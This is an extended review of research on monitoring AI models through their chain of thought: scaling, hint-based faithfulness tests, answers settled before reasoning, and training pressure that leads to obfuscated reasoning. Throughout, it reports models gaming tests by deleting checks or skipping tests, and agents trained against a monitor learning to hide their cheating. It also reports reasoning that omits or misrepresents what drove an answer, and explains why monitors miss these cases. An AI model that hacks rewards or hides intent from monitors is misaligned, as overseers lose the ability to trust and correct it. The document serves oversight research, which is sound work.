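A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without putting it into text. To test whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models with a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of capability. In general, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly. A developer who chose the small model would use more reasoning tokens and lose a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability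 tax.

The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the exact size of the tax is uncertain. Yang and colleagues' results are also mixed. They conclude that more capable models escape monitoring more often. Their measure of missed misbehaviour rose with size among the DeepSeek models, from 1.2% to 3.6%, but among the Qwen models it was highest for the smallest. Neither comparison held capability constant.

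Larger monitors also generally did better, and reasoning models did better as monitors when they reasoned for longer. When the monitored model was OpenAI's o4-mini, extra effort by the monitor improved detection faster if it could read the reasoning than if it saw only the actions and answer. OpenAI takes this as a sign that CoT monitoring could scale better, because a developer can improve accuracy by giving the monitor more time, though a blocking check may not have that time.

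The researchers also asked the model about its own behaviour after it responded, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" They left the original reasoning in the model's context, and the monitor read both the original and the new reasoning. This improved monitorability on average, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question and not the reasoning behind it, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

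Because the questions come after the response, a developer can save them for suspicious cases. A live system might ask one while it holds a flagged tool call. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and tried only a few question formats. A model might learn to expect such questions.

### Whether the monitor can follow the reasoning

A low monitorability score can mean that the reasoning leaves out the evidence or that the monitor fails to understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to grade the text of each chain of thought directly, with scores from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer.

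The researchers checked the grader by damaging good reasoning. When they encoded the text or replaced words with nonsense, the legibility score fell to half or less, and when they removed important steps, the coverage score fell. They then graded five models' reasoning on difficult benchmark questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

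These scores are high partly because the researchers included only questions that the model answered correctly, to avoid confusing poor reasoning with poor disclosure, and only models that had no reason to hide anything. Coverage also concerns the steps that lead to the answer, not the motive. An agent could write a complete and readable account of how to change a login system without mentioning that the change lets an outsider in.

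A monitor doesn't always need full coverage, because it can fill in simple steps that the model skipped, as Guan and colleagues point out. A fall in legibility or coverage between two versions of a model would be a useful warning for its developer, but high scores don't show that a monitor would catch misconduct.

Even when the evidence is in the text, the monitor may judge the behavior acceptable. In a case from Yang and colleagues, the model wrote that it was relying on misleading metadata in the prompt, and the monitor judged this a reasonable use of the information. As described earlier, their monitors flagged too much far more often than too little, but this case shows that fuller disclosure by the model doesn't guarantee detection.

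### Whether the monitor checks the reasoning

A monitor might also react to the conclusion without checking the reasoning behind it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 hard physics questions. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, two language models annotated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained an error.

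Eight monitor models then looked for the first false step. Without a reference answer, they averaged 63.7% balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity), compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied widely between monitors. Anthropic's Fable 5 caught 73% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall, at 97%, but was one of the least useful monitors because it also flagged 92% of the sound solutions.

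On average, the monitors identified the exact first error in only 26% of flawed solutions. The best step-by-step monitor in the earlier tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues did so in 87%, but on easier material. Finding the first error in frontier physics is hard for anyone. When both the physicists and the annotating models named a faulty step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

The researchers then told the monitors the correct final answer, as evaluations often do. Average balanced accuracy rose to 79.6%, but almost all the improvement in recall came from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning, recall fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. A rule that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the reference would have scored 88.8% on this dataset without reading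 any reasoning.

To test how much the monitors relied on the answer, the researchers kept each solution the same and gave seven of the monitors a false reference:

- When the false reference matched a solution's own wrong answer, the monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true answer, and 39 points fewer than with no reference at all.
- When the false reference contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, although the standard contained no error there.

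The monitors had been told that the reference answer was correct, so it was reasonable for them to rely on it. But reward hacking also produces an acceptable result, such as passing tests, by a bad method. A monitor that gives too much weight to the result could approve the cases it is meant to catch. An evaluation that supplies the right answer will therefore tend to make the monitor look better at checking reasoning than it is.

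The study can't show how well these monitors would detect sabotage. The errors were unintentional, and they undermined the argument for the answer in only 2 of the 24 correct-answer cases. In the coding environments, the agent often wrote that it was about to cheat, but a model that makes an unintentional error gives no such warning. Spotting a stated plan is probably much easier than finding a wrong step in a physics derivation, which would explain why GPT-4o did so well on the first task and many newer models struggled with the second.

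### What survives the criticism of the evaluations

All of these evaluations are stand-ins for what developers care about, catching serious misconduct by a working agent. Critics have objected in particular to how researchers filter the data, the artificial changes they make, and the lack of a true label for each run.

Intervention evaluations have to drop questions on which the hint has no effect, because there is nothing to detect. But questions on which the hint has a weak effect can still produce misleadingly good scores. If a model gives the hinted answer 9 times in 30 without the hint and 10 times in 30 with it, R is 0.1. A monitor that flags one of those 10 hinted answers then gets a perfect adjusted recall.

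Chance can also create apparent effects. The original method kept every question on which the hinted answer was more common with the hint than without it. Guan and colleagues explain that even if the hint does nothing, about half the questions will appear to show an effect. This distorted OpenAI's results in the sandbagging evaluation, where monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run, as it might if the model were learning to hide its intent. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and often weren't the answer the hint had suggested.

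The revised method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether the hint has a clear effect and the other 12 to calculate the score, so a chance result in the first group can't inflate the score. From about step 600 of the training run, fewer than 10% of the questions showed a clear effect, and OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps. The results no longer show the apparent fall, but without those scores this evaluation can't establish whether monitorability held up.

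Filtering also makes it hard to compare models. A hint may sway one model but not another, so the scores for Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash may come from different questions, even though both started with the same set.

The artificial changes are a problem because models can easily mention an obvious hint. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares influences stated explicitly in the prompt with the same influences delivered implicitly. The implicit versions still changed the models' behaviour, but detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings and by 11 points in a third. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its evaluations.

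The lack of a true label matters most for live use, because a live monitor has to judge individual runs. An intervention evaluation can show that a hint caused at least 18 of 24 answers, but not which ones, so researchers can't examine the monitor's individual mistakes. Outcome-property evaluations label each run from its output, but the labelling rule can be wrong. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues counted a run as cheating if the tests passed only because the agent had changed them. That rule misses an agent that writes the expected answers into its code. A rule can also count honest work as cheating when an agent finds a real solution to a task that its designers thought impossible.

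The best-supported finding is that monitors detect more when they can read the reasoning than when they see only the actions. In the coding result, the agent invented its hacks during real training, with no planted hint, and the text search labelled each run. OpenAI's wider comparison filters on what the model did, not on what the monitor could read, so the filter shouldn't favour one kind of monitor. Some independent evidence also supports the link between longer reasoning and easier monitoring. The findings on reinforcement learning and model size are weaker because they rest on two training runs and one family of models.

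The absolute figures don't carry over to other settings. A monitor that caught 95% of instances of two well-known hacks in a coding environment could catch far fewer cases of subtle bias, or of an influence that never appears in the model's reasoning.

### From finished traces to unfinished ones

Nearly all of these results come from monitors that read a whole trace after the model had finished it. Baker and colleagues ran their monitor during training, but it received each attempt in full, including the hack itself. To stop an action, a live monitor has to classify an unfinished trace.

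*PreAct-Bench* (2026) treats this as a separate task, which it calls predictive monitoring. It cuts off the record of an agent's actions before the first openly unethical one and asks the monitor whether such an action will follow. The monitor can answer yes or no, or rate the likelihood from 0 to 5. A blocking check before a tool call is somewhat easier, because the monitor can read the proposed call, though not its result.

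Yeadon and colleagues also compared whole-trace monitoring with a version that showed the monitor one step at a time and hid everything after it. The monitors did worse on average:

| | Whole solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| Exact first error found | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Flawed solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

The step-by-step version also required a separate verdict on every step and flagged a solution if any verdict was positive, so the missing ending may explain only part of the difference. The loss also varied by monitor. Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound solutions when it read them step by step, no more than when it read them whole. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged about 82% when reading step by step, so a system that stopped at each flag would have interrupted most of the sound solutions.

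Even a timely verdict is useful only if the agent can produce an acceptable alternative. Baker and colleagues simulated a control system that rejected any coding attempt the monitor flagged and let the agent try again, up to 32 times. Midway through training, the agent cheated so much that the monitor often accepted none of its attempts, in which case the system would have blocked the cheating but delivered no work.

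The 95% recall might be lower on unfinished traces. The test-skipping agent stated its plan before the edit, but other agents may explain a hack only after carrying it out, and a monitor that reads the whole run can use those later explanations to catch it. To find out how many catches depend on them, researchers could end each trace at the proposed tool call for the hack, before it runs, and measure recall again.

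## When the reasoning leaves out the real cause

Something can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. A monitor then has much less evidence than the test-skipping agent's written plan provided. Researchers can't directly observe what caused an answer, so they usually introduce a cause themselves and check whether it appears in the reasoning.

### The hint test

The standard version uses multiple-choice questions:

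1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with an added cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued option.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it admits that the cue played a part.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, switches to the cued option on 30 and admits using the cue on 9 of those. Its admission rate is 9 out of 30, or 30%, because the 70 questions where it didn't switch are excluded. This excluded group can be large. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025), models kept the correct answer despite the cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many models failed to mention the cue in those cases too. The paper calls this hidden unfaithfulness, which seems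 too strong, because if the cue didn't change the answer, the model hasn't left out a cause.

The usual baseline is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the models disclosed hints they had demonstrably used only 25% to 39% of the time. The study separately examined reward hacks that models learned during reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's findings on training as an early gain in faithfulness that stopped short of full disclosure.

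Although these rates are low, reasoning models seem to do better than ordinary ones. When Meek and colleagues used a cue that offered unethically sourced information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher on their monitorability measure than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The test also becomes less informative as models use the hints less often, because there are fewer switched answers to examine. A LessWrong post on hint-based tests quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. The post itself argues that these tests still mostly work.

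### Thinking text against answer text

The Anthropic figures are more than a year old. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects, and GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Each question came with six kinds of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords linked to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

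| Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the answer | Cases | Share of all 10,506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all the cases, including those in which the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. The reasoning contained a keyword in 9,222 cases, and the answer left it out in 5,820 of them, or 63%. A monitor that searched only the answers would have found a keyword in about 33% of all the cases, compared with about 88% for one that searched only the reasoning.

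The 88% can't be compared with Anthropic's 25% to 39%, because a keyword shows only that a topic came up. Young describes keyword matching as conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also overcount, since some of the keywords, such as "sequence", "source" and "consistent", are common in ordinary reasoning. For the professor hint, a keyword appeared in the reasoning in 97.5% of cases. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), a language model judged the full reasoning, and the faithfulness rate for the same kind of hint was 53.9%. A monitor needs the reasoning to acknowledge that the model followed the professor, and much of the difference probably comes from cases where the reasoning only mentions the professor.

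The 11.8% is also uncertain because Young's definition includes every response that gave the hinted wrong answer, even if the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. Some of the responses with no keyword may be ordinary errors, where the model had no reliance on the hint to disclose.

The gap between reasoning and answer also partly reflects how models format their answers. In the models with the largest gaps, most of the answers that left out the hint were a single letter, which can't disclose anything. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned a hint, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. Across the 12 models, the share of cases where a keyword appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

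Other answers were actively misleading. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included a medical fact that supported option B, but the hint pointed to D. The answer justified D with a detailed account of how diabetes dilutes urine, which appeared nowhere in the reasoning. Young also found passages in which gpt-oss-120b planned what to leave out of its answer.

When models followed the professor's hint, they acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer in 59% of cases, but when they followed information from unauthorised access, they acknowledged it only in the reasoning in 63% of cases. Models were therefore less open in their answers about the more improper source. This matters for customers of hosted models who don't receive the raw reasoning, because their monitors may have to work from the answer.

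### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model's reasoning can omit the real cause of its answer because the model settled on that answer before writing anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested for this with a simple activation probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numerical states as input. The probe could often predict the final answer from the states just before the reasoning began. *Committed Before Reasoning* describes a similar experiment in which researchers pushed the internal state in the direction the probe had found, and the answer changed in over half of cases. This suggests that the early state helps determine the answer and doesn't merely correlate with it.

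Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at each point in the reasoning text, using three methods. They used a probe to read the model's internal states, made the model answer immediately, and had a monitor (Gemini-2.5-Flash) read the text so far and name an answer only if the text showed that the model had reached one.

On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up much later. In one example, a question asked DeepSeek-R1 what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the answer was over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 traces on this benchmark, the probe's confidence stayed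 at 90% or more throughout.

On the hardest GPQA questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the text grew, with zero meaning that both gained equally:

| Model | Easier questions (MMLU) | Harder questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

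The gap almost vanishes for DeepSeek-R1 on hard questions but only halves for gpt-oss-120b, so difficulty explains a good deal without explaining everything.

Text that a model writes after choosing its answer may only justify that choice, which is a problem for a monitor even when the model isn't misbehaving, as when it immediately knows a history term. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined the smaller gpt-oss-20b on maths problems and found a point in each trace after which later steps seemed to have no effect on the answer. Before that point, the model often seriously considered several answers. The earlier part of a trace may therefore be better evidence of why the model chose its answer, even though the later part usually reads more like an explanation.

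Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) reports that, on ordinary questions, some models gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justified each with a different argument. Reasoning models did this less than others but were not entirely faithful either.

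### The case for hard tasks

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, July 2025) argues that the earlier failures came from tasks the model could do without its reasoning. A model can follow "I think the answer is A" without working anything out, so its reasoning may only justify an answer it already has. When a task does require the reasoning, the necessity argument applies and a monitor can read the steps.

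According to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, models prompted to evade a monitor succeeded only when they received detailed strategies or repeated attempts. This is encouraging for detecting serious misconduct, which is more likely to involve long planning than using a multiple-choice hint is. But telling a model to hide something can also make it easier to catch. In the paper's own tests, monitors detected 60% to 94% of the influences that came with an instruction to conceal them, because the instruction leaked into the reasoning.

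METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in tests where models could use clues to answer otherwise infeasible questions. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed its reasoning to make use of a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. The monitor can work even when the reasoning isn't an honest account, because a model that decodes a complicated clue leaves the decoding in the text, whether or not it says it used the clue.

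Yeadon and colleagues report that MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, found lower monitorability when an added cue mainly affects the final response than when an added condition shapes the intermediate steps. Where a cause enters the work seems to matter because a cue that changes only the final response needn't affect anything the monitor reads before it.

The implicit-influence paper tested the same idea by making a cue harder to use. Models had to choose a flight. In the easy version, the prompt mentioned in passing that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws. In the hard version, the prompt split this information into a chain of facts about the airline's operator, its contractor and the contractor's fine, scattered through the text. The researchers confirmed that the models could connect the facts when they reasoned but not when they had to answer at once.

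The monitor caught 51% of the choices that the cue had changed, up from 12%. This large improvement supports Emmons and colleagues, but the monitor still missed about half the cases, even though the researchers had told it which cue to look for. The result may understate what a developer with access to the full reasoning could achieve, because three of the seven models were Claude models, for which the monitor received only summaries.

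### When needing the reasoning isn't enough

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses mathematically a limit noted earlier: the reasoning that a task requires need not include the incriminating part. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property of the output that the monitor wants to detect. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

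I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information that the reasoning adds to the prompt about the output is the sum of two parts, which are what it reveals about the monitored property and what it reveals about the rest of the output. If the model needs its reasoning to do the task, this sum must be above zero, but all of it could come from the second part. For example, an agent might need pages of reasoning to write 10,000 lines of code but none to plant one bug in them, so its reasoning would reveal a lot about the code without revealing anything about the bug.

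Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, turn this distinction into four levels:

- Level 0: the model may be able to reach the answer without its reasoning.
- Level 1: it needs the reasoning to reach the answer, but the influence that the monitor is looking for could enter separately.
- Level 2: that influence can't enter separately from the reasoning, though it may only tilt many steps slightly.
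- Level 3: the model has to spend a continuous stretch of processing mainly on that influence.

To find failures above level 0, they gave models hard classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid patients with one of ten conditions based on 22 attributes. They removed one attribute at a time from the prompt and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis, estimating each rate from 1,000 samples of reasoning. For the level 1 test, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without reasoning, so it was very unlikely to have settled on the answer before it began to reason.

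The main results are for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct diagnoses, and a record entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its chain of thought. Models often repeat every attribute at the start and then ignore most of them, so a second language model judged whether the reasoning used each one. The researchers checked samples of these judgments by hand and agreed with about 93% to 95%.

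They then tested whether these influences could have bypassed the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute, added the attribute to the prompt, and made the model answer at the point where it had originally settled on a diagnosis. If the attribute bypassed the reasoning, this should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced only about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence apparently worked by changing what the model wrote, though the model never named the attribute.

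This is good evidence against the simple rule that any reasoning a model needs will be readable, but it is weaker evidence about misconduct. A patient's sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, so the model had no reason to hide it and no particular reason to mention it. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. The score also doesn't penalize over-reporting, so a model that called every attribute influential would get a perfect score.

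As Bürger and colleagues say, their results are compatible with those of Emmons and colleagues, whose tasks very likely reached level 3. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model must think about the harmful part for long enough, but they haven't shown how long that is. The reply therefore seems sound for harms that themselves require sustained thought, such as a sabotage plan with many dependent steps.

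Chain-of-thought monitoring fails for harmful acts that take the model little reasoning. An agent can paste a password into a public message or delete the only backup with one short command. Favouritism can take even less thought. In the implicit-influence experiments, models changed an essay's grade when they learned that the grader's boss had written it. If the harmful part of a long task is small, monitoring can still miss it because the model can reason only about the rest.

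How easy a task is also depends on the model. Most models in the implicit-influence paper needed written reasoning to connect a chain of six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed it only when the chain reached 15 links. A more capable model may therefore be able to cause a harm without writing out the steps that another model would need to write.

### How this turns into misses and false alarms

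A monitor tends to miss a problem when the reasoning omits its real cause. A false explanation can make a miss more likely, because a monitor that finds a plausible explanation has no reason to look for another. A stronger monitor may not solve this. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks on which carefully prompted frontier models and human reviewers frequently did no better than chance. The researchers chose these tasks because reading the reasoning fails on them, so the results show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

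A monitor can still flag an answer that was changed by a cue the reasoning doesn't acknowledge, but sometimes only because it flags nearly everything. Yang and colleagues estimated how often such unacknowledged changes occurred by multiplying the rate of changed answers by the rate at which the cue went unacknowledged. For the cue that offered unauthorised information, the estimate ranged from 29% to 45% across six models. As described earlier, the monitor missed few of the changed answers but also flagged a great many that the cue hadn't changed, so its low miss rate is poor evidence that it identified the real cause.

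False alarms arise when the text contains a suspicious reason that didn't drive the action. The model may have considered the idea and dropped it. Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that many such changes of mind are real. Reconsiderations appeared in 3.3% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning steps on MMLU when the probe showed some doubt, compared with 1.5% when the probe was confident throughout. Since some reconsiderations appeared even when the probe was confident, some of the doubts in the text may never have affected the decision.

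A model can also invent a reason. Suppose it writes that it is choosing B because of a leaked answer key, when it would have chosen B anyway. A flag that attributes the choice to the key would be incorrect, but a developer might still want to see the case because the model stated a willingness to use leaked material. Whether the flag counts as a false alarm depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect improper influence or improper intent.

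### How much reassurance an empty flag gives

When a monitor raises no flag, the chance that the action is harmful falls, but by an amount that depends on recall:

remaining risk = b × (1 − recall) / [b × (1 − recall) + (1 − b) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Suppose b, the share of actions that are harmful, is 1 in 100 and the false-alarm rate is 2%. The recall figures below come from the coding hacks that Baker and colleagues studied and from the two versions of the flight-booking cue.

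| Kind of case | Recall | Remaining risk with no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Known coding hacks | 95% | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Cue that needs several steps of reasoning | 51% | about 1 in 200 |
| Cue the model can use at once | 12% | about 1 in 110 |

In the first row, the absence of a flag makes harm about 19 times less likely, but in the last row it barely changes the original risk of 1 in 100. A live monitor returns the same result in all three cases, so its operators can't tell from that result which row applies.

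Ordinary product decisions can lower recall further. The implicit-influence paper tested an instruction that a developer might use to reduce bias, which told models to focus on relevant factors. The cues still changed the models' choices, but detection fell from 16% to 5% in one setting. An operator who saw fewer flags after adding the instruction might conclude that it had removed the bias.

When a monitor flags nothing, that result also covers only what it was checking for. In an example from *OwlSight* (2026), the monitor gave a positive verdict when checking whether a claim favouring answer B had swayed the model, and a negative verdict on the same reasoning when checking whether a claim favouring C had. Both verdicts were correct. Similarly, a monitor that checks for test tampering may correctly find none in a session where the agent leaked a password.

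Developers can find out in advance when an empty flag is weak evidence of safety. Bürger and colleagues propose measuring how far dangerous behaviours depend on written reasoning. The simplest version is to have the model attempt a harmless stand-in for the behaviour with its reasoning switched off. If the model succeeds, developers have to rely mainly on a blocking check on the tool call for that behaviour. If it fails, a clean trace is somewhat more reassuring, though the thyroid results show that a model could need its reasoning for the task and still leave out the part that matters.

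## What training pressure does to the reasoning

A developer could use a monitor that catches most cheating as a training signal, lowering the reward whenever it flags an attempt. The model should then learn to stop cheating, but it could also learn to stop writing about cheating, since either change avoids the penalty. Any training signal that favors some reasoning text because of how it reads puts optimization pressure on the CoT. If the text no longer reveals the misbehaviour it accompanies, the result is called obfuscated reasoning.

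### Why a bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem

The simplest version of such a reward is:

reward = task reward − penalty × flag

Here flag is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of them. Hacks always pass. The average rewards are then:

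| Kind of attempt | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Hack with flagged reasoning | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Hack with unflagged reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 0.5, even the flagged hack earns more than honest work. With a penalty of 2, the flagged hack earns much less than honest work, but the unflagged hack still earns the full reward. Its lead over honest work grows from 0.6 with no penalty to 0.7, because the monitor's false alarms reduce the reward for honest work.

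The large penalty can still reduce cheating at first. If the monitor catches 95% of hacks, hacking earns an average reward of 1 − 2 × 0.95 = −0.9, so training favours honest work. But the 5% of hacks that the monitor misses earn 1 each, and reinforcement learning makes the text that led to them more likely. As such text spreads, recall falls. Once recall drops below 35%, hacking again earns more reward than honest work, since 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3.

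This can happen without the model knowing about the monitor or deciding to deceive it, as long as the model varies how it writes. Baker and colleagues note that how much good and bad behaviour remains depends on which is easier to learn and which earns more reward, so a penalty might work well where honest work is easy and hacks are hard to carry out without discussing them.

In an October 2026 working paper, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden reach a similar result using a formal model of auditing, according to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In the model, a higher chance of inspection deters some violations but gives the remaining violators more reason to conceal theirs. Gans and Holden also consider an agent that gets credit only for completing a task that can't be solved. Stopping earns nothing, so an unauthorised attempt can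 be the better choice if the agent has only the task reward to lose. Giving credit for recognising that the task can't be completed safely makes stopping more attractive. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how trained models behave.

### The penalty experiment

Baker and colleagues tried the penalty on the less advanced kind of agent from their second experiment. Its instructions prohibited changing the tests or the testing framework, but the software allowed such changes, so a program could detect this cheating without a monitor.

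In training, one agent's reward depended only on the test results. A second agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests and its reasoning did not trigger a GPT-4o monitor, which saw only the reasoning.

| | Trained on test results alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | Fewer | More |
| Total cheating | More | Less, but still a significant amount |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | Almost all | Almost none |

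The penalty reduced total cheating but made the monitor useless. Undetected cheating rose, because the first agent had cheated openly. A developer who saw only the flags would have concluded that the penalty had worked almost perfectly.

OpenAI published a typical example from the penalised agent. Its reasoning discusses why a counter goes up when it shouldn't and proposes a fix to the code, but the agent then removes the check from the test. The last line of the reasoning hints at this by mentioning adapting the test as an alternative to fixing the code. That line follows what reads like ordinary debugging, and it is much less explicit than the other agent's "This should skip all tests."

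The penalty did harm only later in training. Early on, the penalised agent found more genuine solutions than the other agent and cheated no more often. A developer who could measure the true rate of cheating might stop training at that point and keep the benefit. Outside an experiment, developers often can't measure it, so Baker and colleagues suggest leaving the reasoning unrestricted.

They also compared the penalty with using the same monitor as a filter, the simulated control system described earlier. When the monitor only rejected finished attempts, the unpenalised agent's hacks rarely got through. The same filter made almost no difference to the penalised agent, which had already learned to produce attempts the monitor would accept. From about a quarter of the way through training, the penalised agent got far more hacks past the filter than the unpenalised agent did, but this was partly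 because the unpenalised agent delivered less work.

The main limitation is that the monitor could read the agent's reasoning but not see its actions. Removing a check from a test is easy to spot in the edit, and OpenAI acknowledges that hacks this simple escaped only because of this limit. The researchers imposed it to isolate the effect on the reasoning text. Training with a penalty from a monitor that also read the edits would presumably have reduced this hack, though the experiment doesn't show what the agent would have learned instead.

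The hack also needed very little thought. Baker and colleagues say that more complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, which fits the necessity argument, but they expect this difficulty to shrink as models get better at working without written reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty can remove a model's tendency to state its plans, but much weaker evidence that a penalty can teach a model to do hard planning without writing it down.

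OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models and advises "extreme caution" with light pressure. A company that wants to show users reasoning that complies with its content rules can have a separate model write a summary and leave the original alone. Baker and colleagues accept that keeping the reasoning readable may involve a tradeoff, which they call a "monitorability tax."

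### How grading the output changes the reasoning

A developer can avoid penalizing the reasoning directly by showing the grader only the output. However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) shows that training on outputs can still obfuscate the reasoning, and describes two ways this happens.

The first is generalisation. A model that learns to make its output look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too, which is the indirect pressure that Korbak and colleagues warned about.

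Penalising only the final message can also train a model to leave a hack out of its reasoning, because the model writes its reasoning first and the output depends on it. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, and a grader that sees only the final message subtracts 1 if the message admits the hack. The message admits the hack half the time if the reasoning discusses it, and one time in ten if the reasoning doesn't mention it. The average reward is then 0.5 when the reasoning discusses the hack and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training favours leaving the hack out of the reasoning even though the grader never reads it.

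Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. A developer can use separate models to write the reasoning and the output, so that what one learns doesn't carry over to the other. Or the developer can apply the output penalty only to the output's tokens, so that it doesn't reinforce the reasoning that came before. In their experiments, these changes gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability than ordinary training. Neither is enough alone. For example, restricting the penalty to the output's tokens leaves the first problem in place if one model still writes both texts.

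Baker and colleagues list other indirect pressures. If users see a summary of each response's reasoning when choosing between two responses, their preferences will affect the reasoning. The example responses used to train a model before reinforcement learning may contain reasoning that is hard to monitor, and later training could strengthen it. A length penalty meant to save money could push reasoning out of the text and into the model's internal states. Baker and colleagues expect each of these pressures to matter less than training directly against a monitor, but they did not measure them.

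Indirect pressure may already have affected commercial models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of training. He thinks Anthropic's models don't clearly separate the thinking field from the output and sometimes reason in the output, where graders see it, so that training on the output also trains the reasoning. The post offers no measurement that would separate this cause from others.

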